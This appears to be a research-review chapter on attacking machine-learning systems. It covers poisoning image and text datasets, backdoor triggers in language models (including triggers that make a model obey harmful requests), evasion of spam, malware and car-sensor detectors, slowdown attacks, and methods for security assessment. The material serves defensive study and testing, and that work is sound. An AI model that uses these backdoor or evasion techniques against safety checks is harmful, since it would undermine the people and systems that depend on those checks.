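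Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, which anyone can buy and use to serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset later. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. Carlini and colleagues bought some of these domains, served no pictures, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads in six months that they could have poisoned.

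"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" reports a test on a private copy of LAION-400M. The researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image model on the result. They chose images whose captions suited the attack and whose domains would have cost $1,000 in total to buy. The model misclassified a picture of the attacker's choice 60% of the time. In a similar test, the attack made a safety filter label a chosen picture obscene more than 90% of the time.

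Attackers can also corrupt training data through Wikipedia. Developers train on snapshots of the site, which copies its articles in a predictable order on published dates. An attacker who edits an article just before it is copied can get the edit into the snapshot, even if volunteers remove it from the live page within minutes, as they usually do with vandalism. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits, and their estimate ignores the bans that anyone trying this on that scale would probably face.

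The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs may depend little on the size of the dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls 0.1%, which would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

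The spammer, by contrast, would need 80 messages instead of eight if the filter's training set were ten times as large and "refinance" ten times as common. This is probably because genuine emails also contain "refinance" and offset the spammer's effect on its score, while ordinary text hardly ever contains a backdoor's trigger. If so, the number of poisoned examples needed should stay constant for backdoor triggers, but not for attempts to change how a model treats ordinary inputs.

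Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a language model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Further training on clean text weakened some of their backdoors, and they did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Their results also concern language models, not malware classifiers. Severi and colleagues used a training set of only one size, so we cannot tell from their experiments whether the effect on a malware classifier depends on the number of poisoned files or on their share of the training set.

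### When clean data makes the poison stronger

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where adding clean data to a poisoned training set strengthened the poison's effect instead of diluting it. In one experiment, they trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, all with a white patch in one corner and the label "7", together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The network then classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. When they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. The network almost never made this mistake on images without the patch.

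The first dataset is ambiguous because every 0 to 4 in it has both the patch and the label "7", so the network can associate the label with the digit's shape as easily as with the patch. Adding clean images of the same digits ruled out the shape and left the patch, so the backdoor spread to digits that the attacker had not poisoned. Adding extra images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 did not have this effect. The poison was harmful even without the clean data, since the network classified patched 0s to 4s as 7s almost every time in both cases.

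The effect was larger in language models. Clarke and colleagues had a model that was under orders to answer in German write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the original model trained on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written without those orders for other users, it answered Michael in German 72% of the time. They suggest a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor $L$, given $n_p$ poisoned examples and $n_c$ clean ones of the same kind:

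$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+n_c}}.$$

The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively, during training. Linking it to the trigger is harder, so $c$ is much larger than $a$. With $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the formula gives a strength of 3% for the 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 76% when the clean lists are included. These values were chosen to illustrate the shape of the effect, so the close match is weak evidence for the formula.

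The experiments used small models and specially constructed data. But an integrator who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could find almost no sign of a backdoor, then create a working one by mixing the batch with good data.

### Attempts against filters in use

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview based on Google's experience, reports at least four large attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Like the spammer in the "refinance" example, groups of spammers marked huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". The overview does not report how much this changed the filter.

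AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records a case that McAfee researchers discovered on VirusTotal. Someone had used a code-rewriting program to produce many variants of one piece of ransomware. Some variants could not run, yet they still counted as members of the same ransomware family. The case shows that a stranger can fill a shared feed with manufactured files, but it is weaker evidence that any product became worse at catching malware.

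Other attacks seem to have gone unused outside research for years. When Nelson and colleagues' paper appeared, Mason (2008) pointed out in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, that researchers had described a very similar attack in 2004 and that he had not seen spammers use it since. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for signs that anyone had bought expired domains to poison the data. The only suspicious domain they found belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

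On its research site, Securelist, the security company Kaspersky describes poisoning as far more dangerous than evasion for one of its spam models, because attackers cannot interact with that model directly.

### Public pipelines and default settings

An attacker who poisons training data has to predict how it will affect a model that someone else trains, and a public training pipeline lets them test this in advance. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, an early study of a widely used type of classifier, assumes that the attacker knows both the learning algorithm and the training data. It describes the second assumption as generally unrealistic, but the assumption is realistic for an open-source component with published data. The attacker can train copies of the model with different poisoned samples and submit the ones that work best.

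An attacker often needs only partial knowledge of the system. In Severi and colleagues' experiments, an attacker with a fifth of the training data did almost as well as one with all of it, and patterns designed on one type of classifier also worked on the other. The attacker did need to know which features the classifier uses, but open-source projects normally publish these.

Default settings add to the problem because many integrators never change them. An attacker who has studied one SpamBayes installation knows the score formula and standard thresholds of most others. If an integrator automatically retrains the filter on all incoming mail, anyone who can send an email can add to its training data. The popular tool for downloading image datasets did not check whether pictures had changed, and it accounted for about three quarters of the requests that Carlini and colleagues received. The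 check they added to the tool is optional, so it helps only people who switch it on.

### What defences for training data stop

*Outlier removal* means deleting training examples that look unusual or do unusual harm. Nelson and colleagues trained small filters with and without each new email and rejected emails that caused many extra mistakes. This method caught every dictionary attack email and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam emails. It could not detect focused attacks, because they harm only a future email. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest another weakness, because Nelson's team tested each email with only 20 other training emails, and poison can behave differently in a larger mixture.

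Severi and colleagues tried three statistical methods against 6,000 poisoned files. One looks for tight clusters of similar files, another (spectral signatures) removes the files that stand out most along the data's main direction of variation, and an isolation forest removes files that are easy to separate from the rest. These are the results for the decision trees, first with a conspicuous pattern and then with one chosen to resemble ordinary harmless programs:

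| Pattern | Defence | Marked malware recognised | Poisoned files removed | Harmless files removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | None | 56% | – | – |
| Conspicuous | Clustering | 71% | 3,372 | 93,430 |
| Conspicuous | Spectral signatures | 67% | 961 | 44,999 |
| Conspicuous | Isolation forest | 99% | 6,000 | 11,480 |
| Inconspicuous | None | 83% | – | – |
| Inconspicuous | Clustering | 84% | 1,607 | 115,282 |
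| Inconspicuous | Spectral signatures | 79% | 328 | 45,000 |
| Inconspicuous | Isolation forest | 84% | 204 | 8,927 |

The isolation forest removed all of the conspicuous poison with modest drawbacks, but only because the defenders knew that the attacker would use the most important features and limited the search to 32 of them. When it searched all the features, it found about 1% of the poison. No method was very effective against the inconspicuous pattern, but making the poison inconspicuous also made the attack considerably weaker.

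A *fixed test set* is a collection of examples that every retrained model must classify correctly before it goes into use. Bursztein recommends using one and also comparing each new model's answers with the previous model's. A fixed set should expose a dictionary attack immediately. It can also reveal a slow attack that changes the filter slightly at each retraining, which comparisons with the previous model might miss. It will not reveal a backdoor unless it happens to contain the trigger, and Severi and colleagues' poisoned classifiers would have passed. The set must also come from a source the attacker cannot tamper with. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) advises researchers to set test data aside early and keep it separate until the final evaluation.

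*Delayed retraining* gives people time to correct bad data. Carlini and colleagues estimated that if Wikipedia waited a day instead of five minutes before finalising a snapshot, editors would catch 90% of the malicious edits they eventually revert, up from 50%. Arp and colleagues recommend waiting for malware labels to settle, because VirusTotal's labels are not always consistent. Waiting does not help against poisoned data that is correctly labelled, and it delays training a filter on new spam and malware.

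*Data provenance* is a record of where each training example came from and whether it has changed since. Six of the image datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied now publish a hash of every picture, which protects anyone who checks the hashes from the expired-domain attack. The check also rejects many harmless pictures. Of 2.9 million pictures from one older dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest. Hashes do not help if a picture was already malicious when the maintainer first collected it.

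Provenance records let an integrator limit how much any one user contributes, as Bursztein advises, although spammers can evade the limit by buying accounts in bulk. If a source later turns out to be poisoned, the integrator can use the records to find which examples to delete. The integrator then has to retrain the model without them, because deleting an example from the dataset does not remove its effect from the weights.

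## When does one component's failure become the system's failure?

An attacker who fools a component does not always fool the system around it. A car may recognise a stop sign before an attack on its camera takes effect, and a mail filter may happen to send a misidentified attachment to a scanner that catches it. The outcome depends on how the system uses the component's output and whether another part can correct an error.

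### The roles a model can play

A model is the *sole decision-maker* when the system acts on its output without any other check. A door that unlocks whenever a face recognition model reports a match is only as secure as that model.

A *gate* determines whether the rest of the system examines an input. The marketplace's gun classifier is a gate, because the human reviewer sees only the listings it flags. If it flags 60% of the guns and the reviewer recognises 99% of those, the marketplace stops about 59% of all the guns, and even a perfect reviewer could not raise this above 60%. Developers also put classifiers in front of language-model agents to screen out malicious instructions, and any instruction the classifier misses reaches an agent that may act on it.

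A *router* chooses which part of the system examines an input, as Magika did in Gmail. A model can also be *one vote among several*, when the system takes the majority answer or blocks anything that any model flags.

The integrator decides what role a component plays in a system, and the component's maintainer may never learn of it. When the file-type classifier Magika misidentifies a file, the error does little damage in a file browser that uses Magika to pick icons, but in a mail filter it can let malware through.

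### What a misled router costs

Suppose a mail filter has a specialised scanner for each type of file. Let $r$ be the chance that a malicious file reaches the right scanner, $s$ the share of malicious files that the right scanner detects, and $w$ the share that a wrong scanner detects. Out of all malicious files, a share $r$ goes to the right scanner, which catches $r\times s$ of the total. The remaining $1-r$ go to a wrong scanner, which catches $(1-r)\times w$. The system's detection rate is therefore

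$$D = r\,s+(1-r)\,w.$$

If the right scanner detects 95% of malware and a wrong one detects 5%, then

$$r=99\%:\; D\approx 94\%,\qquad\qquad r=10\%:\; D= 14\%.$$

Both scanners work exactly as well as before, but the filter now misses 86% of malware instead of 6%.

Rewriting the formula as $D=w+r(s-w)$ shows that routing matters more when the gap in detection rate between the right scanner and the wrong ones is larger. It also shows where an integrator should spend money. With $r$ at 10%, improving the right scanner from 95% to 99% raises detection only from 14.0% to 14.4%, because few files reach it. Improving the other scanners so that they catch half of the malware outside their speciality raises detection to 54.5%.

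The 10% corresponds to the attack's 90% success rate against Magika, but the 14% is not an estimate for Gmail, because the formula leaves out Gmail's other defences. The formula also assumes that the attacker's changes do not affect what the scanners detect. However, it is too optimistic in one respect, because $r$ is an average over many files. An attacker who has the router's parameters can check in advance where each file will go and send only the misrouted ones. For those files $r$ is zero, and detection falls to 5%.

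*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* suggests that many security systems probably depend on a fragile component in this way.

### Backups that fail together

An integrator can add a second detector and block anything that either of them flags. If each detector misses a share $m$ of attacks, the chance that both miss the same one is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2+\rho\,m(1-m),$$

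where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when a miss by one detector tells you nothing about the other, and 1 when they always miss the same inputs. If each detector misses 10% of attacks, both miss 1% when $\rho$ is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1. In the last case the second detector adds nothing.

Tests on ordinary inputs can make a backup look much better than it is. Suppose an integrator runs the public copy of Magika alongside a privately retrained copy, and each is wrong about 1% of ordinary files. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about one file in 10,000. But the ten-byte attack described earlier, which was prepared on the public copy, fooled that copy 90% of the time and a retrained one 35% of the time. Because those rates add up to 125%, between 25% and 35% of the altered files would fool both copies. The backup still helps,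 but the two copies would fail together thousands of times more often than the integrator expected.

A backup is more useful if it works differently from the component it backs up. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks on the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones. Benchmarks show that combining several kinds of sensor protects a vehicle against attacks on one of them. Some drones carry several motion sensors that resonate at different frequencies, so a single sound cannot disturb all of them.

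Attackers have also defeated systems that combine sensors. One team that the review covers made a physical object that simultaneously misled a car's camera and its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Another team manipulated only the lidar data, but in a region where lidar dominated the combined result, so the camera in effect could not correct the error.

The rule for combining votes also matters. If three detectors each wrongly flag 1% of legitimate files, and their mistakes are independent, a filter that blocks every file that at least one detector flags will block about 3% of legitimate files. A majority vote blocks far fewer, but an attacker then has to fool only two of the three detectors.

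### Faults in the code between models

Every model in a system can work as its maintainer intended while the code connecting the models is insecure. Evtimov and colleagues, who had full access to deployed machine learning systems at Microsoft, found that vulnerabilities often came from how ordinary program logic combined the outputs of several models. Making each model more accurate did not fix these faults.

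An entrance system might use one model to check that a live person is in front of the camera and another to recognise the face. If the first model cannot decide, it returns no answer, and the system's code counts anything other than "fake" as live. An attacker then only has to make the first model return no answer, which is easier than making it return "live". The integrator can fix this by changing a line of code, but testing either model alone would never reveal the flaw.

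Evtimov and colleagues observed a pattern of cascading failures. When one model failed to stop an invalid input, later models had to process data unlike anything they were built for. If an attacker had designed the input, this could compromise the whole system. Even when the input was merely strange, the later models behaved unpredictably in ways that revealed information an attacker could use.

Connections between models also make repairs slower. Code that processes a model's output often depends on the scores following a particular pattern. Suppose the marketplace's old classifier usually gives guns a score of about 0.9, and the site flags anything above 0.8. If a new version separates guns from other objects better but gives guns a score of about 0.7, the site would stop flagging most of them. Some systems at Microsoft had to run old models alongside new ones until the new ones had produced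 enough data, so known weaknesses often persisted for a long time.

The same investigation also found that attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt against a whole system, even when they knew every software component and all of the model's parameters. A system can therefore gain some protection by refusing further inputs after several suspicious ones. This matters for integrators of public models because an attacker who has the model usually has no copy of the surrounding system to practise on. Evtimov and colleagues do not name the systems or count the faults, so their findings show what can go wrong in practice but not how often.

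### Why fooled detectors did not make a car run stop signs

Researchers have studied how a component's failure affects the whole system most thoroughly in self-driving cars. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, found that how much an attack reduced a detector's precision was a poor guide to how much it reduced safety. Faint changes to the camera images often made the detector report objects that did not exist, but many of these were at the roadside, where they hardly affected the car's route.

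Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested published attacks that use printed patterns to hide stop signs from a detector. They printed the altered signs at full size, put them beside a real road and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4. They used the films to measure how often each of four public detectors missed the sign at each distance. They then ran a simulated car with standard software for tracking objects, planning and steering, and randomly deleted its detections of the stop sign at the measured rates.

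Averaged over all distances, the most successful attack fooled its detector 71.2% of the time, and the average for all five attacks was about 45%. But in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, the usual speeds on roads with stop signs, none of the attacks made the car cross the stop line.

Two ordinary features of the car absorbed the errors. One is the *tracker*, which remembers objects from one camera frame to the next. With the settings used in Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, the tracker forgets an object only after six consecutive frames without it. The other is the braking distance. A car travelling at speed $v$ that can slow down at a rate $a$ needs a distance of

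$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 30 miles per hour with hard braking, this is about 15 metres. Hiding the sign when the car is closer than that makes no difference, because the car has either started to brake or can no longer stop in time. The attacker has to make the tracker forget the sign, or never notice it, before the car gets that close.

The attacks mostly worked at long range, where the sign looks small, and failed near the point where the car had to brake. One of them hid the sign in only 9.6% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. Its chance of hiding the sign throughout a given run of six frames is $0.096^6$, or less than one in a million. For an attack that hides the sign in 98% of frames, the chance is 89%.

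The 71.2% also overstates the effect of altering the sign. It averages results from nine distance ranges, and in the five ranges beyond 20 metres this detector could not detect an unaltered stop sign either. By the same calculation, the detector would miss an unaltered sign 66% of the time.

### Attacks designed around the whole car

The published attacks had failed partly because their designers had considered only the detector. Wang's team trained the pattern on signs at the sizes they would appear on camera, since an approaching car records many frames in which the sign is small and few in which it is large. They also concentrated on the distances between the farthest point at which the detector can recognize a sign and the last point at which the car can still stop.

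The table gives results for three detectors from the widely used YOLO family. The original attacks caused no violations at any of these speeds. A dash marks speeds left out of the comparison because the car did not reliably stop even for an unaltered sign.

| Detector | Detector fooled, original attack | Detector fooled, redesigned attack | Violations at 25 mph | At 30 mph | At 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
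| YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 100% | – | – |
| YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 40% | 100% | – |
| YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 10% | 80% | 100% |

On average, violations rose by about 70 percentage points. The average rate at which an attack fools a detector was a poor guide to whether the car would stop. For YOLO v2, correcting the sign sizes alone raised that rate from 71.2% to 74.2%, but raised violations from 0% to 90%. The remaining 10% required a further adjustment to the pattern.

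The original zero-violation result also depended on the car's settings. In a further test at 35 miles per hour, an unmodified attack on YOLO v5 caused no violations when the car could brake hard. When the car braked more gently, the attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with another driving system's settings. A car that brakes gently has to detect the sign from farther away, where the attack works better.

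Pedestrians were less well protected than stop signs. Wang and colleagues tested a printed T-shirt that hides its wearer from a detector. The original design led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and a redesigned version led to collisions in 82%. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the stop sign result as a reason to test attacks on real hardware, but it also cites Sato and colleagues' finding that patches on the road surface could make a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react.

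### Commercial cars and a memory for signs

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), largely the same team, tested real cars. They borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 car models, all from best-selling brands in the United States. They prepared three published attacks on public detectors, then tried to use them to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from the cars' own recognition systems, whose parameters are secret.

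Attacks never worked in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector, and worked in all three attempts in the other two. The success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on other academic models. Both successes were against the same car's stop sign recognition. The attack with the best record in the original papers failed on every car, while the one with the worst record was one of the two that worked. An integrator could not have predicted from the published success rates which attack would work on which car.

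The team also discovered that three of the four cars remember signs by location. After seeing a sign for one second, these cars still remembered it a minute later, and forgot it only when they had driven past the place where it had stood. Suppose a car has $m$ separate chances to notice a sign, and an attack succeeds at each of them with probability $p$. To hide a real sign, the attacker has to succeed every time, but a fake sign has to fool the car only once:

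$$P(\text{hide})=p^m,\qquad P(\text{fake})=1-(1-p)^m.$$

If $p$ is 50% and the attacker has five chances, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time and gets the car to accept a fake one 97% of the time. The memory that protects the car from hidden signs therefore makes it more vulnerable to fake ones. The researchers applied this reasoning to one published method and estimated that, against detectors it was not designed for, it would succeed 12% of the time at hiding signs and 64% of the time at faking them.

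Memory probably does not explain most of the failed attacks on the real cars, though. The only car without this memory resisted every attack, and the car that was fooled had it. The tests were also run at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign. That gave the cars more than 20 seconds to detect the sign, compared with less than four at 30 miles per hour, so some of these attacks might work better on a road.

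Trackers can amplify errors in a similar way. The *SoK* review describes how an attacker could use laser pulses to create a false vehicle some distance ahead of a car. Current equipment can rarely place it close enough to trigger braking directly. But if the false vehicle appears to move towards the car over several frames, the tracker accepts it as real, the software predicts a collision, and the car brakes hard.

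### Models that drive the whole car

Some newer driving systems use *end-to-end* models, which turn sensor data into a planned path or steering commands without separate programs for detection, tracking and planning. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on two publicly released end-to-end models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in a simulator where each driving decision affected the car's next sensor readings. The attacks imitated blur caused by sound waves that disturb a camera's stabiliser, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and faint changes that make detectors report objects that do not exist.

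The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light. With every camera image blurred, Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 0.1 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. Blurring only about two images a second lowered Transfuser's score to 36 and Interfuser's to 70. The models crashed even though their other sensors worked normally throughout.

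Interfuser's score generally fell less under attack, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to a safety controller that restricts what the model can make the car do. The controller also made Interfuser drive so cautiously that it ran out of time on the route even without an attack, which is why its normal score was only 74.

These results do not show that end-to-end models are more fragile than the modular car in the stop sign study, because blurring every image is a much cruder disturbance than putting a pattern on one sign. All of the scores also come from a single 1,130-metre route, and some make little sense on their own. Under the strongest interference, Transfuser scored 0.3 when every image was affected, 100 when every fourth image was, and 22 when every eleventh was. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which tests newer driving models that reason about the scene, explains how this can happen. Pushing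 an already unstable car off its path sometimes prevents one accident while causing another. The collapse under constant blur is convincing because it happened to both models, but the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Attacks that make the system too slow

An attacker can also disable a system without getting it to accept anything harmful. When one model's output determines how much work the next one must do, a small change to an input can increase that work enormously.

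Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AESOP*, demonstrated this on a traffic-monitoring system that they built from trained public models. A detector finds people and cars in each image. It sends people to a face recognition model and cars to a model that reads number plates, which needs about 32 times as much computation per item. The cost of an image is therefore roughly

$$C = C_{\text{detector}} + n_{\text{people}}\,c_{\text{face}} + n_{\text{cars}}\,c_{\text{plate}}.$$

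An attacker makes faint changes to an image so that the detector reports hundreds of cars that are not there. Ten ordinary images produced six requests to read a number plate, while ten altered images produced 9,315. The system took half an hour to process the altered images instead of 17 seconds, a 96-fold slowdown.

Several common engineering measures gave the following results:

| Conditions | Images per second | Plate requests processed | Plate requests dropped |
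|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.578 | 6 | 0 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0 |
| Detector must be more confident | 0.009 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Same, with requests processed in batches | 0.018 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Same, with limited queues | 0.396 | 199 | 5,377 |

Raising the detector's confidence threshold did little because most of the false cars had very high confidence scores. Limiting the queues between models restored about two thirds of the normal speed, but only because the system discarded 96% of the requests. A full queue would discard real cars along with false ones. An operator who watched only the number of images per second would think the system had mostly recovered.

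In a separate test with 100 images, altering just one cut the speed by about half. Knowing how the models are connected helps the attacker a great deal. On five simpler systems, Li and colleagues increased the computation by up to 2,407 times when they steered work to the most computationally demanding model. The best earlier attack, which targeted only the detector, increased it by 117 times. The simpler systems used partly untrained models, so these figures reflect how the models were connected more than how any real product would perform. When the attacker had to prepare the images on a different detector, the increase was between 4 and 58 times.

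In all these tests, the attacker could change the digital image itself. This is realistic for a website that accepts uploads, but harder for a roadside camera, where an attacker would have to put something in front of the lens or break into the connection.

An overloaded security filter must either let through or hold back the inputs it has no time to examine. If it lets them through, an attacker can flood the filter and send malware while it is busy, so an attack on availability becomes an attack on integrity. If it holds them back, it blocks legitimate mail along with the malware.

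## How is the security of the whole system assessed?

An assessment has to cover both the component and the system around it. It has eight steps, each of which should produce evidence that someone else can check.

| Step | Evidence it produces |
|---|---|
| List every learned component, including those in purchased software | The source and exact version of each model, and a note of what suppliers would not disclose |
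| State what each decision protects | The harm that each kind of wrong output could cause |
| Write the threat model | The attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, with reasons for anything left out |
| Decide what belongs to the trusted computing base | The components whose failure alone would defeat the system |
| Attack each component | Success rates for attacks of increasing strength |
| Carry the failures through the full system | How often a fooled component leads to a wrong action |
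| Measure the harm and the attacker's cost | The damage each attack does, and the cheapest way to do it |
| Repair and retest | The same measurements after the repair, from attacks designed against it |

Nasr and colleagues took most of these steps with Gmail, from writing a threat model to attacking the repaired filter.

### An airport drone alarm

Suppose an airport buys an alarm that warns the control tower when a drone approaches a runway. Radar picks up moving objects, a camera turns towards each one, and an object detector examines 20 frames of video. The alarm sounds if the detector finds a drone in at least five of those frames. The contractor downloaded the detector from a public collection and fine-tuned it on photographs of drones.

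The sales brochure lists no other model, but the airport's assessors find two more when they question the suppliers. The radar maker's software contains a learned filter that discards objects moving like birds, and a language model drafts a report after each alarm. Assessors can easily miss models like these because nobody at the airport chose them. A complete bill of materials from each supplier would have listed both.

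The assessors then write down what depends on each decision. If the bird filter discards a drone, the camera never turns towards it. If the detector misses a drone, the alarm does not sound, and if it mistakes a gull for a drone, the tower stops flights unnecessarily. A mistake by the language model spoils a report, but the alarm has already sounded by then.

Next, the assessors define the threat model. The attacker wants to fly a drone over the airport's runway without setting off the alarm. They can change the drone's surface and route, but not the radar signal or the video. They can download the public detector but probably do not have the fine-tuned version. The assessors assume the attacker has it anyway, because *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends that testers follow Kerckhoffs's principle.

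The assessors exclude attackers who want to close the runway from the assessment, and they record the reason. These attackers can fly an ordinary drone in plain sight, and a better detector would only raise the alarm sooner.

To decide which models belong to the trusted computing base, assessors replace each one with a program that always gives the most harmful answer. When they replace the bird filter or the detector, a test drone reaches the runway and nothing else reacts, so both belong to the trusted computing base, but the language model does not. This test requires no skill in attacking models. It is a harsher version of the driving study in which researchers deleted a simulated car's stop sign detections at measured rates.

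### Measuring attacks of increasing strength

An attack's success rate means little without the size of the change the attacker made. A *security evaluation curve* plots a model's performance against attack strength, starting from no attack.

In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, first published in 2014, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017) used these curves to compare eight spam filters, made by combining two learning methods with four vocabulary sizes. They trained each filter on 10,000 emails and tested it on the next 10,000. Their attacker knew each filter's weights and could add or disguise up to a set number of words in every spam email. Without an attack, all eight filters performed about equally well, so an ordinary test could not have shown which to choose. Under attack, their scores fell at very different rates and reached zero between 30 and 50 changed words.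 One filter with a vocabulary of 20,000 words did best at every attack strength. An integrator who drew the curves would have got a more robust filter without losing accuracy when there was no attack.

The method also works for poisoning, where the strength of an attack is the attacker's share of the training data. Biggio and colleagues compared two settings of a network intrusion detector. The setting that did slightly better on clean data did worse than the other once attack samples made up only about 1% of the training data. The other setting's performance hardly changed until that share passed 30%.

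The curves can also show that a test was badly run. In a digital test of the drone detector, an attacker who can change every pixel without limit can erase the drone, so the curve must eventually reach 100% success. If it levels off at 60%, the attack is faulty. Carlini and colleagues list other warning signs, such as random noise doing more damage than calculated changes, or success rising when the attack runs for twice as long. They stress that a defence can pass every check on their list and still be useless.

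Assessors usually try several attacks, and can go wrong when they combine the results. Suppose a striped pattern hides the drone in half of the test photographs and a dotted pattern hides it in the other half. Each has a 50% success rate, but an attacker who picks the right pattern for the conditions always succeeds. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends choosing the best attack for each input before averaging. Write $c_a(i)=1$ if the model is right about input $i$ under attack $a$, and 0 if it is wrong. Then

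$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_a c_a(i)\;\le\;\min_a\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_a(i).$$

The model's accuracy is 0% against an attacker who can choose among attacks (the left side) and 50% against the best single attack (the right side).

### Attacks designed against the defence in use

Suppose the contractor adds a defence that rounds every colour value before the detector sees it. Standard attacks use the gradient to decide which way to change each colour. Rounding removes the gradient, because a tiny change to a colour usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the contractor reports that the attacks all failed. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating which way to change each colour, and include it when checking the result. The detector is then about as easy to fool as before.

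An *adaptive* attack is one designed after a defence is complete, using everything the attacker knows about that defence. In 2017, hardly any researchers tested their defences against adaptive attacks. By 2020 nearly all of them did, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the tests were still too weak. They chose 13 defences presented at leading machine learning conferences and got past every one, although almost all of the inventors had tried adaptive attacks. Many inventors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out what would break the new one.

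Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to attack the 13 defences, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those the inventors had tried. When a defence had many parts, defeating one or two was often enough. Most of the defences added no robustness. The team chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so they were not a random sample, but all had passed expert review. An integrator should therefore give little weight to a supplier's claim that a model withstood a standard set of attacks.

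The paper concludes that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked against all 13 defences. That conclusion was fair for the fixed attack programs of 2020, but it may be out of date now that AI agents can read a defence's code and revise their own attacks.

Assessors also need the defence's code. Carlini and colleagues report that researchers who tested a group of defences in 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking the rebuilt versions. The airport could spare its assessors that rebuilding work by making access to the code and the fine-tuned weights a condition of the purchase.

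### Attacks that still work in the world

An attack that works on a digital photograph may be impossible to carry out with a real drone. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the *feature space*, the numbers a model works with, from the *problem space*, the real objects those numbers represent. The paper names four constraints on attacks in the problem space. The table applies them to the paper's experiment with Android apps and to the drone.

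| Constraint | Malicious app | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the attacker can make | Adding code | Covering the surface in printable colours, choosing the route |
| What must keep working | The malicious behaviour | Flight, and whatever the drone carries |
| What must look normal to a person | The app as a whole | Little, unless somebody is watching the sky |
| Processing the attack must survive | Removal of unused code | Distance, haze and video compression |

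Real changes also have side effects. Let $z$ be the real object, $T$ the attacker's change to it and $\varphi$ the conversion of an object into the model's numbers. If $x$ stands for the original numbers and $\delta$ for the change the attacker wants, then

$$\varphi(T(z)) = x+\delta+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is everything else that changes along the way. A film that gives the drone the right colours may also shine in the sun, which could help the attacker or ruin the attack. Attackers usually cannot calculate $\eta$ in advance, so they have to try things out, and so do assessors.

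Pierazzi and colleagues tested their approach on DREBIN, a classifier of Android malware, and on a hardened version of it, using about 170,000 apps. They copied code from harmless apps into malicious ones and arranged it so that it would never run. Every malicious app they successfully altered got past the classifier, and altering one took a few minutes on average. The hardened version forced them to change more features but stopped none of the altered apps. These figures exclude apps on which their tool crashed. Pierazzi and colleagues also assumed an attacker who knows everything about the classifier, which is realistic for a public component. They checked that the altered apps would install and start, but not that every function still worked.

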